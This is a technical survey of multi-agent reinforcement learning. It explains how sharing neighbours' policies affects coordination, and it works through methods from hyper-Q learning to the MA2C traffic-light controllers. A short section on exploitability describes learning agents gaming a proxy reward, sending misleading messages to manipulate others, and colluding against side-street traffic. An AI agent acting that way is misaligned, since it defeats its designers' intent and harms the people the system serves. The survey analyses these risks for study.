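# Sharing neighbours' policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning: effects on coordination and exploitability

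## Agents that learn side by side, and why a neighbour's policy matters

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher later. Researchers have applied the method to systems too large for one controller, such as a city's traffic lights or a platoon (a column of vehicles driving close together).

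In a multi-agent system, what one agent should do depends on what its neighbours are about to do. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to give agents this information. Some methods estimate other agents' behaviour, and others provide short summaries of it, called policy fingerprints. In traffic research from 2019 and 2020, neighbouring lights send each other their action probabilities. Such messages can help a group coordinate, but they also let each agent change what the others do, which can work against the people who built the system.

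### One light at one intersection

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, simulated a five-by-five grid of intersections, with one agent controlling each. Every five seconds, the agent's action is to pick one of five phases, which are the permitted combinations of red and green. Its state records, for each incoming lane, how long the first car has waited and how many vehicles are approaching within 50 metres. Five seconds later, the simulator returns a reward, which is the negative of the sum of the queue lengths and 0.2 times the waiting times. Five seconds of waiting therefore lower the reward as much as one more car in the queue.

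The policy is the rule that turns the state into a probability for each phase. Here it is a neural network whose five outputs sum to one, and the light draws its next phase at random with those probabilities.

A phase that empties one lane now may cause a jam some minutes later, so training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all later rewards with a discount on distant ones:

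Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The traffic grid uses γ = 0.99, so a queue that forms 100 steps from now (a little over eight minutes) counts about 37% as much as one that forms now. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy.

Actor-critic learning trains two networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value function. After each batch of experience (120 steps in the grid, or ten minutes of traffic) the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the critic's prediction, and the difference is the advantage of that action. Suppose the critic predicts −40 for a state and the light then collects −30. The advantage is +10, and the update makes the chosen phase more likely in that state. In symbols:

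advantage = Rₜ − V(sₜ)

actor loss = − average of [ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × advantage ]

critic loss = ½ × average of [ (Rₜ − V(sₜ))² ]

In practice, Rₜ consists of the rewards up to the end of the batch plus the critic's estimate for the state where the batch ended. The actor therefore depends heavily on the critic. If something changes that the critic does not observe, its predictions go wrong, and the actor receives credit or blame for events it did not cause.

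### Many lights on one network

A single controller for the whole grid would have to choose among 5²⁵ joint settings, about 3 × 10¹⁷. It would also need every measurement in the city at once. Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, object that this adds delay and makes failures more frequent. They study networked control instead, in which many local controllers run one connected system and each communicates only with its neighbours. The communication links form a graph, and an agent's neighbours are the agents it is directly linked to. Vehicles, sensors and energy stores can form such networks too. The agents train offline in a simulator, where each agent's update can use rewards from the whole network. Once deployed, a traffic light has only its own measurements and its neighbours' messages.

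One difficulty is partial observability, which means that an agent can observe only part of the system's state. A traffic light whose detectors reach 50 metres cannot distinguish an empty road from one with thirty cars just out of range, although the two may call for different phases. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, point out that even perfect knowledge of the optimal policy would not help such an agent, because it cannot tell which state it is in. In a team, communication can partly remedy this. Agents observe different parts of the system and so hold different beliefs about the rest. *When to Communicate* (2026) attributes the value of communication to this difference, because one agent can often resolve another's uncertainty.

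The other difficulty would survive even if every light had a view of the whole city. It is non-stationarity, the changing of an agent's environment, from its own viewpoint, because the other agents in it are still learning. Chu, Chinchali and Katti write the probability that agent i, after taking action aᵢ in state s, finds itself in state s′ as

pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · p(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

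The subscript −i stands for all agents except i, and the sum runs over every combination of actions they might take. The last factor describes where the cars go, given what all the lights do, and it stays fixed. The factor π₋ᵢ is the other agents' joint policy, which training changes after every batch.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose agent i holds its eastbound lane at red for one step, and the lane fills up with probability 0.8 if the neighbour upstream releases traffic towards it and 0.1 otherwise. While the neighbour releases traffic one time in five, the lane fills with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. Later in training, the neighbour releases traffic nine times in ten, and the same red light in the same state fills the lane with probability 0.73, although neither the road nor agent i's behaviour has changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for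 Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) observes that an agent's expected return can rise or fall while its own policy stays the same.

This happens because the other agents are learning, not merely because they are present. If they stop learning, the sum above becomes fixed and ordinary single-agent methods suffice, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017). While they are learning, the usual proofs that training will converge do not apply.

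It is less clear how much damage this does in practice. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, reports that agents that ignore one another can fail to converge but often perform acceptably. One reason, according to Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, is that an agent that trains on fresh experience can gradually track the others as they change. The problem becomes serious when the agent also trains on stored experience, which mixes data from periods when the others behaved quite differently. Chu and colleagues warn that in the traffic grid, even actor-critic learners that use fresh batches may make inconsistent updates from one batch to the next, because their neighbours' policies have changed in between.

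### What it is worth to know the neighbour's probabilities

A small game isolates the effect of such a mixture. Agent i and one neighbour each choose A or B, for example an east–west or a north–south green wave. Agent i receives a reward of 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. If the neighbour chooses A with probability p, agent i's expected reward is 10p from A and 6(1 − p) from B, so A is better when p exceeds 0.375.

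Now let the training data come in equal parts from a period with p = 0.2 and a period with p = 0.9.

| Neighbour's probability of A | Agent i chooses A | Agent i chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| Equal mix of the two | 5.5 | 2.7 |

An agent that cannot tell the periods apart learns only the bottom row, so it always plays A and averages 5.5. An agent that receives p as an input can use the upper rows. It plays B in the first period and A in the second, and averages (4.8 + 9.0) / 2 = 6.9. The whole gain of 1.4 comes from the first period, where B earns 4.8 and A earns 2.0. More data would not help the agent without p, because its estimates are already correct for the mixture of periods.

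The simplest argument for sharing policies, which Foerster and colleagues state in general form, is that an agent's value estimates become stationary again once they take the other agents' policies as an input. The learning problem then becomes a single-agent problem again, though a much larger one.

Knowing p helps in this game only if it changes which action is best. If the two periods had been p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, A would have been best in both, and knowing p would not have helped. The information also has to be current. Agents in these systems act at the same time, so a message can carry only the probabilities from the previous step. An agent that plays A because p was 0.9 earns 2 if p has since dropped to 0.2.

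A more serious limit appears when the neighbour is learning too. Suppose it has the same payoffs and both agents start near p = 0.2. Each learns that the other favours B and responds with B, so they settle on B and earn 6 each. Neither can improve by switching alone, although both would earn 10 if they switched together. Maisonhaute and colleagues include this kind of trap, in which a poorer equilibrium hides a better one, among the known difficulties of independent learners. Knowing p doesn't remove the trap, because it helps each agent respond to the other's current behaviour, while escaping may require one of them to behave differently first.

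### Four things that agents can share

"Sharing policies" refers to several practices in the literature. Evidence for one does not carry over to another, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of shared content.

Observations are the simplest thing for agents to share. When a traffic light sends its queue counts to a neighbouring light, the neighbour in effect gains longer-range detectors. Maisonhaute and colleagues connect this kind of sharing with partial observability, and say that messages about intended actions mainly address non-stationarity.

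A hidden state is the set of numbers an agent's network uses to keep a running memory of what it has observed. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers it a natural thing to send to other agents, because it reflects both the agent's past observations and something of what the agent is likely to do. DIAL and CommNet established the practice in 2016. They used a differentiable channel, a message link that training gradients pass through, so the receiver's errors change how the sender writes its messages. The designer does not decide what the numbers mean, and a person cannot easily interpret them by inspection. With many agents, the messages also tend to become redundant and clog the channel.

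In the game, p stood for the current action probabilities. A light with five phases has five of them. The policy is a rule that covers every situation, and these probabilities are its output in just one. A neighbour that receives them learns what the light will probably do under present traffic, but not how it would react if the traffic changed.

Network parameters, or weights, are the rule itself, so an agent that had its neighbour's weights and inputs could compute p for any situation. Foerster and colleagues dismiss the weights of a deep network as far too large to serve as another agent's input. Weng and Lee (2026) use a very small network in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with five inputs, 96 hidden units and two outputs, but even that works out at 770 weights and biases, compared with a single number for its current probability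 of cooperating.

More often, agents share parameters to learn faster. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished sharing sensations from sharing learned policies, and found that sharing policies speeds up learning but requires more communication. Many later systems go further and run all agents on one network, which is what "shared-policy" means in Weng and Lee's title. Sharing a network does not give an agent information about what its neighbour is about to do, because two traffic lights with identical weights but different queues will have different action probabilities.

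Agents that share weights can still fail to cooperate, as an experiment by Weng and Lee shows. They placed 900 agents on a lattice, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect. All agents used one network, and each received its own last action and those of its neighbours as input. Cooperation collapsed as random exploration in training increased. It held up better when Weng and Lee divided the agents among ten separate networks, and also when they added signals about training progress and the level of exploration to each agent's input. The benefit of the added signals fits the account of non-stationarity above, since the agents previously had no information about how the population's behaviour was shifting. But it is at best indirect evidence for sending action probabilities,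 because the signals described the training schedule rather than any particular neighbour. A prisoner's dilemma also rewards defection in a way that a well-designed traffic objective should not.

Real protocols also combine these contents. Chu, Chinchali and Katti's NeurComm protocol sends states, action probabilities and hidden states together, so a gain over silent agents is not enough evidence that the probabilities helped.

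### Three ways in which a group can be exploitable

Once agents communicate, a policy has two inputs. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) writes it as πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ, m₋ᵢ), where τᵢ is the agent's own history and m₋ᵢ is the messages from the others. Whatever controls those messages can therefore influence the agent's action. In the game above, suppose the neighbour plays A with probability 0.2, but its message gives the probability as 0.9. Agent i then plays A and earns 2, when it could have earned 4.8.

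In game theory, the exploitability of a strategy is the amount that an opponent gains by playing the best response to it. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors is fully exploitable, because the opponent can always choose paper. Picking each option at random a third of the time is not exploitable at all, even if the opponent knows the probabilities. Communication can matter here too. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) cites experiments with a system named IC3Net in which opponents learned to stop communicating to avoid being exploited. But this measure applies to contests, and the lights of one city have no opponent, so three other failures matter more for them.

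The whole group may game its proxy reward, the measured quantity on which the agents train in place of what the designer wants. Suppose the designer of a traffic-light system wants short journeys, but the reward only penalises queues at detectors. Every light can then score well, without deceiving the others, while drivers wait where no detector counts them. Better coordination can make this worse, because some ways of raising the proxy reward need several lights to act together.

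One member may manipulate the rest by sending messages that lead them to act for its benefit and against their own interests. This requires a conflict of interest. If the neighbour in the A/B game has the same payoffs as agent i, a false message lowers both agents' payoffs equally, and training gives the neighbour no incentive to send one. Nominally cooperative systems can still contain such conflicts. In the traffic grid, Chu and colleagues gave each light a reward that put less weight on more distant lights, so two lights some distance apart had slightly different objectives.

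A subgroup of agents may also collude. Two traffic lights on the same avenue could learn to coordinate a green wave in both directions while traffic on the side streets waits. Each light would gain from the other's help, and neither would mislead the other. Some definitions of collusion require only that the members gain while outsiders lose, and others require that the members break a rule of the system. Under the first definition, the two lights collude as soon as their green wave delays side-street traffic. Under the second, they collude only if the city had prohibited it.

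## 2003 to 2018: estimating, summarising and messaging other agents' policies

### Hyper-Q learning

The idea of making another agent's policy part of the input is older than deep reinforcement learning. Tesauro, in *Extending Q-Learning to General Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2003), called his version hyper-Q learning. It builds on Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Each step moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state s′:

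Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. For a single agent in an unchanging environment, the estimates converge to the correct values, given enough exploration and a suitable learning rate. Earlier extensions to several agents kept such guarantees by assuming that each agent could see the others' payoffs, and that all agents ran the same algorithm and played as game theory prescribes. A hyper-Q agent only needs to observe the others' actions.

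The method changes two things in the rule above. The agent evaluates a mixed strategy x, meaning a full set of action probabilities, in place of a single action. The state also gains an entry y, the agent's estimate of the other agents' current mixed strategies:

Q(s, y, x) ← Q(s, y, x) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, y′, x′) − Q(s, y, x) ]

In the A/B game of the previous section, y is the neighbour's probability p of choosing A, and a hyper-Q agent would hold separate values for p = 0.2 and p = 0.9. The agent isn't told p, so it has to estimate it from the neighbour's actions, which takes time. Tesauro's simpler estimator is a moving average that shifts 0.5% of the way towards each new action. If the neighbour jumped from 0.2 to 0.9, the average would need about 57 actions to pass 0.375, above which A is the better reply. A traffic light that acts every five seconds would make the wrong choice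 for nearly five minutes. Tesauro's other estimator applies Bayes' rule to a grid of possible strategies and gives recent actions more weight.

With an accurate y, hyper-Q faces an ordinary single-agent problem whenever the other agent's strategy is fixed or changes by a fixed rule that depends only on the current strategies. Tesauro mentions that an opponent could follow such a rule if players had to announce their probabilities, or if the hyper-Q player chose to announce its own. He tested this case in rock-paper-scissors with an opponent that received the hyper-Q player's exact probabilities at every step and shifted its own slightly in whatever direction would raise its immediate payoff. Hyper-Q learned to exploit this predictable response, even though the opponent had full knowledge of its current policy. The opponent's probabilities kept cycling instead of settling at one third each,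 and the hyper-Q player earned a positive average payoff.

Tesauro also found that better information did not always help. Against an opponent that adjusted its strategy using only its own rewards, hyper-Q earned more with Bayesian estimates of that opponent's strategy than with the true strategy. He could not explain why.

The method's main weakness is the size of its table. Tesauro's grid had 325 possible strategies for each player, so a game with three actions and only one state needed 325², or 105,625, entries. A traffic light with five phases has 20,475 strategies on a grid of the same spacing, so the table for that light and one neighbour would need about 419 million entries for every traffic state. Tesauro conceded that the grid version scales badly and hoped that other ways of approximating the values would make the method practical. Gauderis, Denoodt and colleagues (2023) later proposed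 a more efficient variant, which relies on similar states tending to bring similar rewards.

### Why stored experience goes stale

Deep networks replace the table, but they have far too many weights to feed to another agent. The networks that Foerster and colleagues used in 2017 have 16,384 weights between their two hidden layers of 128 neurons alone. An agent with four teammates would therefore receive more than 65,000 extra inputs, alongside an observation of five numbers per visible unit. These inputs would also change with every update, so the agent would have only a few thousand episodes, in which hardly any set of weights appears twice, to learn how they affect its return.

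Foerster and colleagues addressed a narrower problem. Deep Q-learning trains on random batches of past steps stored in a replay memory. Reusing old steps makes better use of the data, and mixing them keeps the network from overfitting to recent ones. With several learners, though, old steps reflect outdated policies, so researchers had kept the memory short or switched it off.

One remedy is to reweight the old data. Foerster and colleagues stored, with each step, the probability that the other agents had given to the actions they took. When training later drew that step, its squared error received the weight

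w = π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) now / π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) when stored

This is importance sampling. In the A/B game, suppose the agent stored its data while the neighbour chose A with probability 0.2, and the neighbour now chooses A with probability 0.9. Steps in which the neighbour chose A receive the weight 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and steps in which it chose B receive 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The weighted averages are 9.0 for playing A and 0.6 for playing B, exactly the values for p = 0.9, although all the data came from p = 0.2.

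With several neighbours, the weight for a step is the product of their individual weights. If four neighbours had all changed in this way, a step in which all four chose A would receive the weight 4.5⁴, or about 410. Such steps would make up one in 625 of the stored data but carry about two thirds of the total weight, so the estimate would depend heavily on a few rare samples. Foerster and colleagues limited the variance by clipping the weights to between 0.01 and 2, among other adjustments, which introduced some bias. In the example with one neighbour, clipping 4.5 to 2 has the same effect as using 0.8 for p when its true value is 0.9. Even without clipping, the correction is exact only when agents see the full state. Under partial observability, other terms in the value equation also depend on the other agents' policies, and the weights do not correct these.

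### A fingerprint made of two numbers

Their other remedy is to label the data in an agent's memory with a number that marks the stage of training it came from. This is enough because the agent only needs to tell apart the policies that produced that data, not every policy its teammates could have, and those policies follow one another along a single path as training proceeds.

Foerster and colleagues added two such numbers, the training iteration and the exploration rate ε, to each agent's observation. The exploration rate is the probability that an agent takes a random action instead of the one it currently estimates to be best. They lowered ε steadily from 1.0 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training episodes, so it closely tracked how competent the other agents had become.

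In the A/B game, if p was 0.2 early in training and 0.9 later, the iteration number distinguishes the two periods as well as p would. Agents don't need to send it to each other, because they all have access to it. But it contains no information about a particular teammate, so it would not help if one teammate learned in an unusual way. Once training ends, both numbers stop changing. This fingerprint therefore supports the argument for conditioning on others' policies, but it is not evidence for sending action probabilities between neighbours, which came later.

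The agents fought small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with three marines against three or five against five. A separate agent controlled each marine and saw only the part of the map around that marine. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy and always attacked. The agents earned reward for the damage they did and for the team's remaining health at the end. To do well, they had to take up good positions together and concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time.

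Foerster and colleagues ran each battle with a feed-forward network, which uses only the current observation, and with a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from step to step. In every case, agents without a replay memory performed poorly and agents with plain replay did better. The table shows the effect of adding each remedy to plain replay.

| Network | Battle | Importance weights | Fingerprint |
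|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 3 against 3 | slight gain | large gain |
| Feed-forward | 5 against 5 | slight gain | large gain |
| Recurrent | 3 against 3 | no gain | no gain |
| Recurrent | 5 against 5 | no gain | clear but smaller gain |

Using both remedies together was no better than the fingerprint alone. The importance weights did little because most of them shrank towards ε as exploration declined, so few stored steps had much influence on learning. The fingerprint discards no stored steps and lets an agent carry over what it learned from one stage of training to another.

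Recurrent networks gained less because they already had much of the information. Early in training, marines wander at random, and an agent that remembers the last few steps can recognise this. To check this explanation, Foerster and colleagues trained a recurrent network without fingerprints and found that a linear model could predict ε reasonably accurately from its hidden state. An agent that can infer its neighbours' policies from their behaviour gains less from being sent those policies, which matters for later systems because most of the networked controllers that followed have a memory.

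### Messages shaped by the receiver's errors

In a parallel line of work, agents learned through training what to send each other. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) compared two ways of learning a code. In the simpler one, a message is treated as another action, and the sender learns by trial and error which messages lead to reward. Success is rare at first, because a useful message brings no reward until the receiver happens to interpret it correctly.

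The other, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), uses the differentiable channel described earlier. During training, the receiver's error L produces a gradient for the sender's weights θ by way of the message m:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂m · ∂m/∂θ

The first factor is how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's error. The second is how the sender's weights would have to change to produce that message.

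A small example from the same work shows why this matters. The sender and the receiver each see one random bit. The receiver chooses between two actions, and the reward is +1 or −1 depending on both bits and the action. Until the two share a code, +1 and −1 follow every message equally often, so a sender that learns from rewards alone makes no progress. The gradient in DIAL also depends on what the receiver saw and did on each occasion, so the positive and negative cases no longer cancel.

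The tasks allowed only one-bit messages after training, but gradients need continuous ones. During training, DIAL therefore added random noise to each message and squeezed the result into the range 0 to 1. The noise made values in the middle of the range unreliable, so the networks learned to send values near 0 or 1, and rounding these to one bit after training lost little information.

In one test, based on a riddle about prisoners, a randomly chosen prisoner visits a room with a light switch each day and may declare that everyone has now been there. The group scores +1 if the declaration is true and −1 if it is false. With three prisoners, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL was faster when the agents shared one network. With four, DIAL with a shared network did best, while trial-and-error learners with separate networks did no better than agents that could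 not communicate. In another task, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to tell its partner which one it was, one bit at a time. DIAL learned a binary code for the ten digits, but trial and error failed at the task.

Foerster and colleagues switched off the replay memory in these experiments because of non-stationarity, which learned messages had not removed. The fingerprint addressed this problem a year later.

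The design of a communication method determines whether its learned messages carry information about the sender's policy. *Learning to Communicate with Reinforcement Learning for an Adaptive Traffic Control System* (2021) applied DIAL to traffic lights with one change, using separate networks with no shared parameters to write messages and choose actions. These messages can report what a light observes, but according to the paper, the networks cannot be separated this way where agents need to communicate strategic decisions.

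### What an average leaves out

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, published a second differentiable design, CommNet, at about the same time. Each agent encodes its observation as a hidden state h. It then receives the average of the other agents' hidden states, or of its neighbours' only, and combines that average with its own:

cⱼ = average of hₖ over the neighbours k of agent j

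new hⱼ = f(hⱼ, cⱼ)

In most of the experiments, the agents did this twice before a final layer turned each hidden state into action probabilities. Averaging keeps the input the same size however many agents there are, makes their order irrelevant, and lets agents join or leave while the system runs.

In one experiment, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 had to pull five different levers, and each knew only its own number. With communication and reinforcement learning, the five pulled 94% of the levers on average, against 59% without communication. However, the baseline was weak, since agents that chose levers at random would reach about 67%.

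The traffic experiment is a better guide. Up to ten cars at a time crossed a junction. Each car could advance or brake, and could see only the squares next to it. A run failed if any two cars collided. Communication reduced the failure rate from 20.6% to 2.2% with feed-forward networks, and from 9.4% to 1.6% with LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. The gain was much smaller on a harder map with four connected junctions. There the rate fell from 26.9% to 22.5%, or to 21.1% when cars averaged only nearby messages, and repeated runs varied by several percentage points.

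Cars that could see nothing still got through without a collision 90% of the time, and communication helped less as the cars' range of vision grew. The messages seem to have worked mainly as a substitute for sight, so the experiment is evidence about partial observability more than about other agents' changing policies. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that most messages were close to zero. A few distinct ones occurred when a car was at a particular spot, and another car tended to brake at the same time.

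Averaging is a drawback when it matters which neighbour sent what. For example, a traffic light might have one neighbour to the west and one to the east, each sending the probability that it will release a group of cars towards the light. The light can give green to only one side, and the average doesn't show which side is more likely to send cars.

| Situation | West sends | East sends | Average received |
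|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A light that receives both numbers gives green to the west in situation 1 and to the east in situation 2, and the predicted cars arrive 90% of the time. A light that receives only the average cannot distinguish the three situations. If situations 1 and 2 are equally common, either choice is right half the time.

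CommNet can partly avoid this because its messages are vectors. If the west light wrote its probability in one position and the east light wrote its own in another, the average would be (0.45, 0.05), and doubling it would recover both numbers. But the agents have to learn this layout in training. A light also sends the same hidden state to every neighbour, even though it is west of one and east of another, so it would have to include its location, and the receiver would have to learn to read it. With more neighbours, the vector needs more positions and each message has less weight in the average.

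Averaging the messages also blurs the training signal. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023) describes how the receiver's loss flows back through the channel as feedback to the other agents. An average has the same derivative with respect to each of its terms, so in a single communication step west and east receive identical gradients from the light, even if only one of them sent a misleading message.

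An average is enough when only the total matters. Tesauro had already pointed this out for games with very many players, where an agent needs to know how the population behaves, not details about individuals. This applies to a market with thousands of traders but not to an intersection with four neighbours. CommNet and DIAL also assume that all agents receive the same reward, so their experiments do not show what happens when a sender would gain from misleading the others.

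### Critics that see the other agents' actions

Another option is to give the information only to the critic. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, in which each agent has its own critic. During training, the critic receives every agent's observations and actions. The actor receives only its own agent's observations, so the agents can act separately after training, when the critics are no longer needed.

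Giving the critic the other agents' actions removes the non-stationarity it would otherwise face. It then needs only the fixed factor p(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) from the formula in the previous section, not the others' changing policies. Old steps in the replay memory still accurately describe how the environment responds.

The critic still uses the other agents' policies, but only to compute its training target, which depends on what every agent would do in the next state. In a simulator, the designer can look this up. Lowe and colleagues also tried a version in which each agent builds its own model of every other agent's policy. The agent trains each model to give high probability to the actions the other agent actually took, and feeds the resulting log-probabilities into its critic.

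This is close to a fingerprint made of action probabilities. But the probabilities are estimates, and only the critic receives them, only during training. The agent also needs the other agents' observations to build its models, so the method still requires shared data.

In the test, a speaker observed which of three coloured landmarks was the target, and a listener could move but could not observe the target. With standard single-agent methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks. With MADDPG, it reached the target 84% of the time. Agents that used inferred policies succeeded as often as agents that used the true ones, and learned almost as fast, although the speaker's model of the listener was fairly inaccurate. This suggests that a critic can work with approximate models of the other agents' policies, but the evidence is thin because it comes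 from one task with two agents.

Because every agent has its own critic, rewards can conflict, so Lowe and colleagues could also train agents in competitive games. In one game, two cooperating agents had to reach a target without revealing to an adversary which of two landmarks it was. The two agents learned to occupy both landmarks, and did so in about 94% of cases. Lowe and colleagues also warned that agents in competitive games can overfit to their opponents' current behaviour and fail when it changes. To counter this, they trained several policies per agent and picked one at random for each episode.

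Each critic's input grows with the number of agents, which is the obstacle for a large network. Lowe and colleagues suggested limiting the input to agents in a certain neighbourhood, but left this for later work.

### Neighbours that average their critics

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, used no central training. Each agent receives a private reward, and the group aims to maximise the average of all agents' rewards over the long run. An agent could work out how to improve its own policy if it knew how good each joint action was for the whole network, but it cannot learn this from its own reward alone.

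The agents therefore pool their critics. At each step, agent i updates its critic's parameters ωᵢ using its own reward, sends the result to its neighbours, and replaces it with a weighted average of its own parameters and theirs:

new ωᵢ = Σ c(i, j) · ωⱼ

The sum runs over agent i and its neighbours, and the weights c(i, j) depend on the network's structure. The agent then improves its policy on its own, using the pooled critic.

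Repeated averaging spreads information beyond immediate neighbours. Suppose three agents stand in a line and their critics hold the values 9, 3 and 0 for some parameter. In each round, every agent gives each neighbour's value a weight of one third and its own value the remaining weight. Ignoring new rewards, the first round gives 7, 4 and 1, and the second gives 6, 4 and 2. All three values approach the mean of 4, which is called reaching consensus, although the two outer agents never exchange a message.

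Averaging the critics does no harm here because they all estimate the same quantity, the return of the whole network. Their estimates differ because each agent has seen only part of the reward. Averaging was harmful in the example with the two neighbouring traffic lights because their reports described different facts, so the average was accurate for neither light.

Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge when the critics are linear functions of fixed features. They did not claim this for deep networks, which they tested only in simulation. They also presented the method as protecting privacy, since no agent reveals its reward or its policy. In that respect it is the opposite of policy sharing. They expected it to withstand malicious attacks because it has no central controller to disable, a claim that later attacks on consensus tested.

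The proof also makes the strong assumption that every agent observes the global state and all other agents' actions. A traffic light whose detectors reach 50 metres, for example, observes neither. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) later combined the two kinds of critic by removing central training from MADDPG and having the agents share critic parameters over a communication network.

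## 2019 and 2020: traffic lights that send each other their action probabilities

In 2019, Chu and colleagues had neighbouring traffic lights send each other their current action probabilities, whereas Zhang and colleagues' agents had kept their policies private. Their method, MA2C (multi-agent advantage actor-critic), also gives less weight to the rewards of distant lights. In 2020, Chu, Chinchali and Katti kept both ideas, added a learned message, and named the new protocol NeurComm.

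### Last step's probabilities as an input

MA2C builds on independent actor-critic learners. Each light has its own actor and critic, receives measurements from its own detectors and its neighbours', and trains on the reward of the whole network. Chu and colleagues note that smaller policy updates would make such learners more consistent from batch to batch but would slow training, so they instead gave each light information about its neighbours' changing policies.

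Foerster and colleagues' fingerprint of two numbers suited Q-learning agents, which explore at random with a probability ε. An actor-critic agent has no ε, but its network already outputs a probability for every action. An MA2C light sends these probabilities to its neighbours, and its own policy becomes

πᵢ(t) = actorᵢ [ sᵢ(t), s_N(t), π_N(t−1) ]

Here t is the control step and N is the set of light i's neighbours. The light chooses its phase using the neighbourhood's current measurements and the action probabilities its neighbours used one step earlier. Its critic receives the same inputs. A light in the middle of the five-by-five grid has four neighbours with five phases each, so the fingerprints add 20 numbers to its input.

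Chu and colleagues cite an earlier traffic-light controller, based on tabular Q-learning, whose messages contained estimates of the neighbours' policies. In MA2C, each light sends the exact probabilities from which it drew its last phase, so no estimates are needed.

A neighbour's fingerprint can change because its inputs change or because training updates its weights between batches. Within a batch of 120 steps, the weights are fixed, so only the inputs can change the fingerprint. The receiving light can partly distinguish the two causes because it also receives the neighbour's measurements. Suppose the neighbour has eight cars waiting on its eastbound lane and gives the eastbound phase a probability of 0.3, then gives it 0.8 for the same eight cars after the next update. If nothing else has changed, the difference must come from learning.

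Early in training, a light's probabilities should all be close to 0.2, and the actor's loss includes a term that discourages the light from settling on one phase too soon. A neighbour that receives five nearly equal numbers learns little except that the sender is still exploring. Foerster and colleagues' ε gave their agents the same information. Later the probabilities become more distinct and describe the particular light's policy, which ε could not do.

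### Is a policy from five seconds ago recent enough?

Chu and colleagues give two reasons why the previous step's probabilities are enough in traffic. Traffic changes slowly over short periods, so a light's policy should be very similar from one step to the next. Traffic is also Markovian, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and policies, so a light doesn't need a long record of its neighbours' behaviour.

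The claim about slow change is plausible for queues, which take several steps to build up or clear, but weaker for moving traffic. The main streets in the grid have a speed limit of 20 metres per second, so a car can travel 100 metres in one step, twice the detectors' range. A light's best phase can also change abruptly, for instance when it has just cleared a queue. Outdated probabilities matter more when the receiving agent's decision is close. In the A/B game of the first section, the best reply changes only at p = 0.375, so an agent loses nothing if it receives 0.9 when the true value has dropped to 0.8.

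The Markov argument applies to the complete state of the network, which no light observes. Chu and colleagues gave each actor and critic an LSTM layer, which keeps a memory of recent steps, because the environment may appear non-stationary to an agent that knows only the current state. They also listed the delay in sending states and fingerprints between intersections as one of the problems to solve before using the method on real streets.

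### Rewards that count for less with distance

Even with its neighbours' fingerprints, a light has trouble predicting the reward of the whole network, most of which comes from places it cannot observe. Chu and colleagues therefore introduced a spatial discount factor α, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of other lights' rewards with their distance:

r̃ᵢ(t) = Σ α^d(i,j) · rⱼ(t)

The sum runs over all lights j, including i, and d(i,j) is the smallest number of links between i and j. With α = 0, each light minimises only its own queues and waiting times, while α = 1 gives all lights the same objective. Chu and colleagues used α = 0.75.

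Suppose three lights A, B and C stand in a row, and their own rewards at some step are −10, −4 and −20. Each light would then train on the following reward.

| Light | α = 0 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −10 − 3 − 11.25 = −24.25 | −34 |
| B | −4 | −4 − 7.5 − 15 = −26.5 | −34 |
| C | −20 | −20 − 3 − 5.625 ≈ −28.6 | −34 |

As before, the return adds up these rewards over the n remaining steps of the batch and ends with the critic's estimate v:

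Rᵢ(t) = r̃ᵢ(t) + γ·r̃ᵢ(t+1) + … + γⁿ·vᵢ(t+n)

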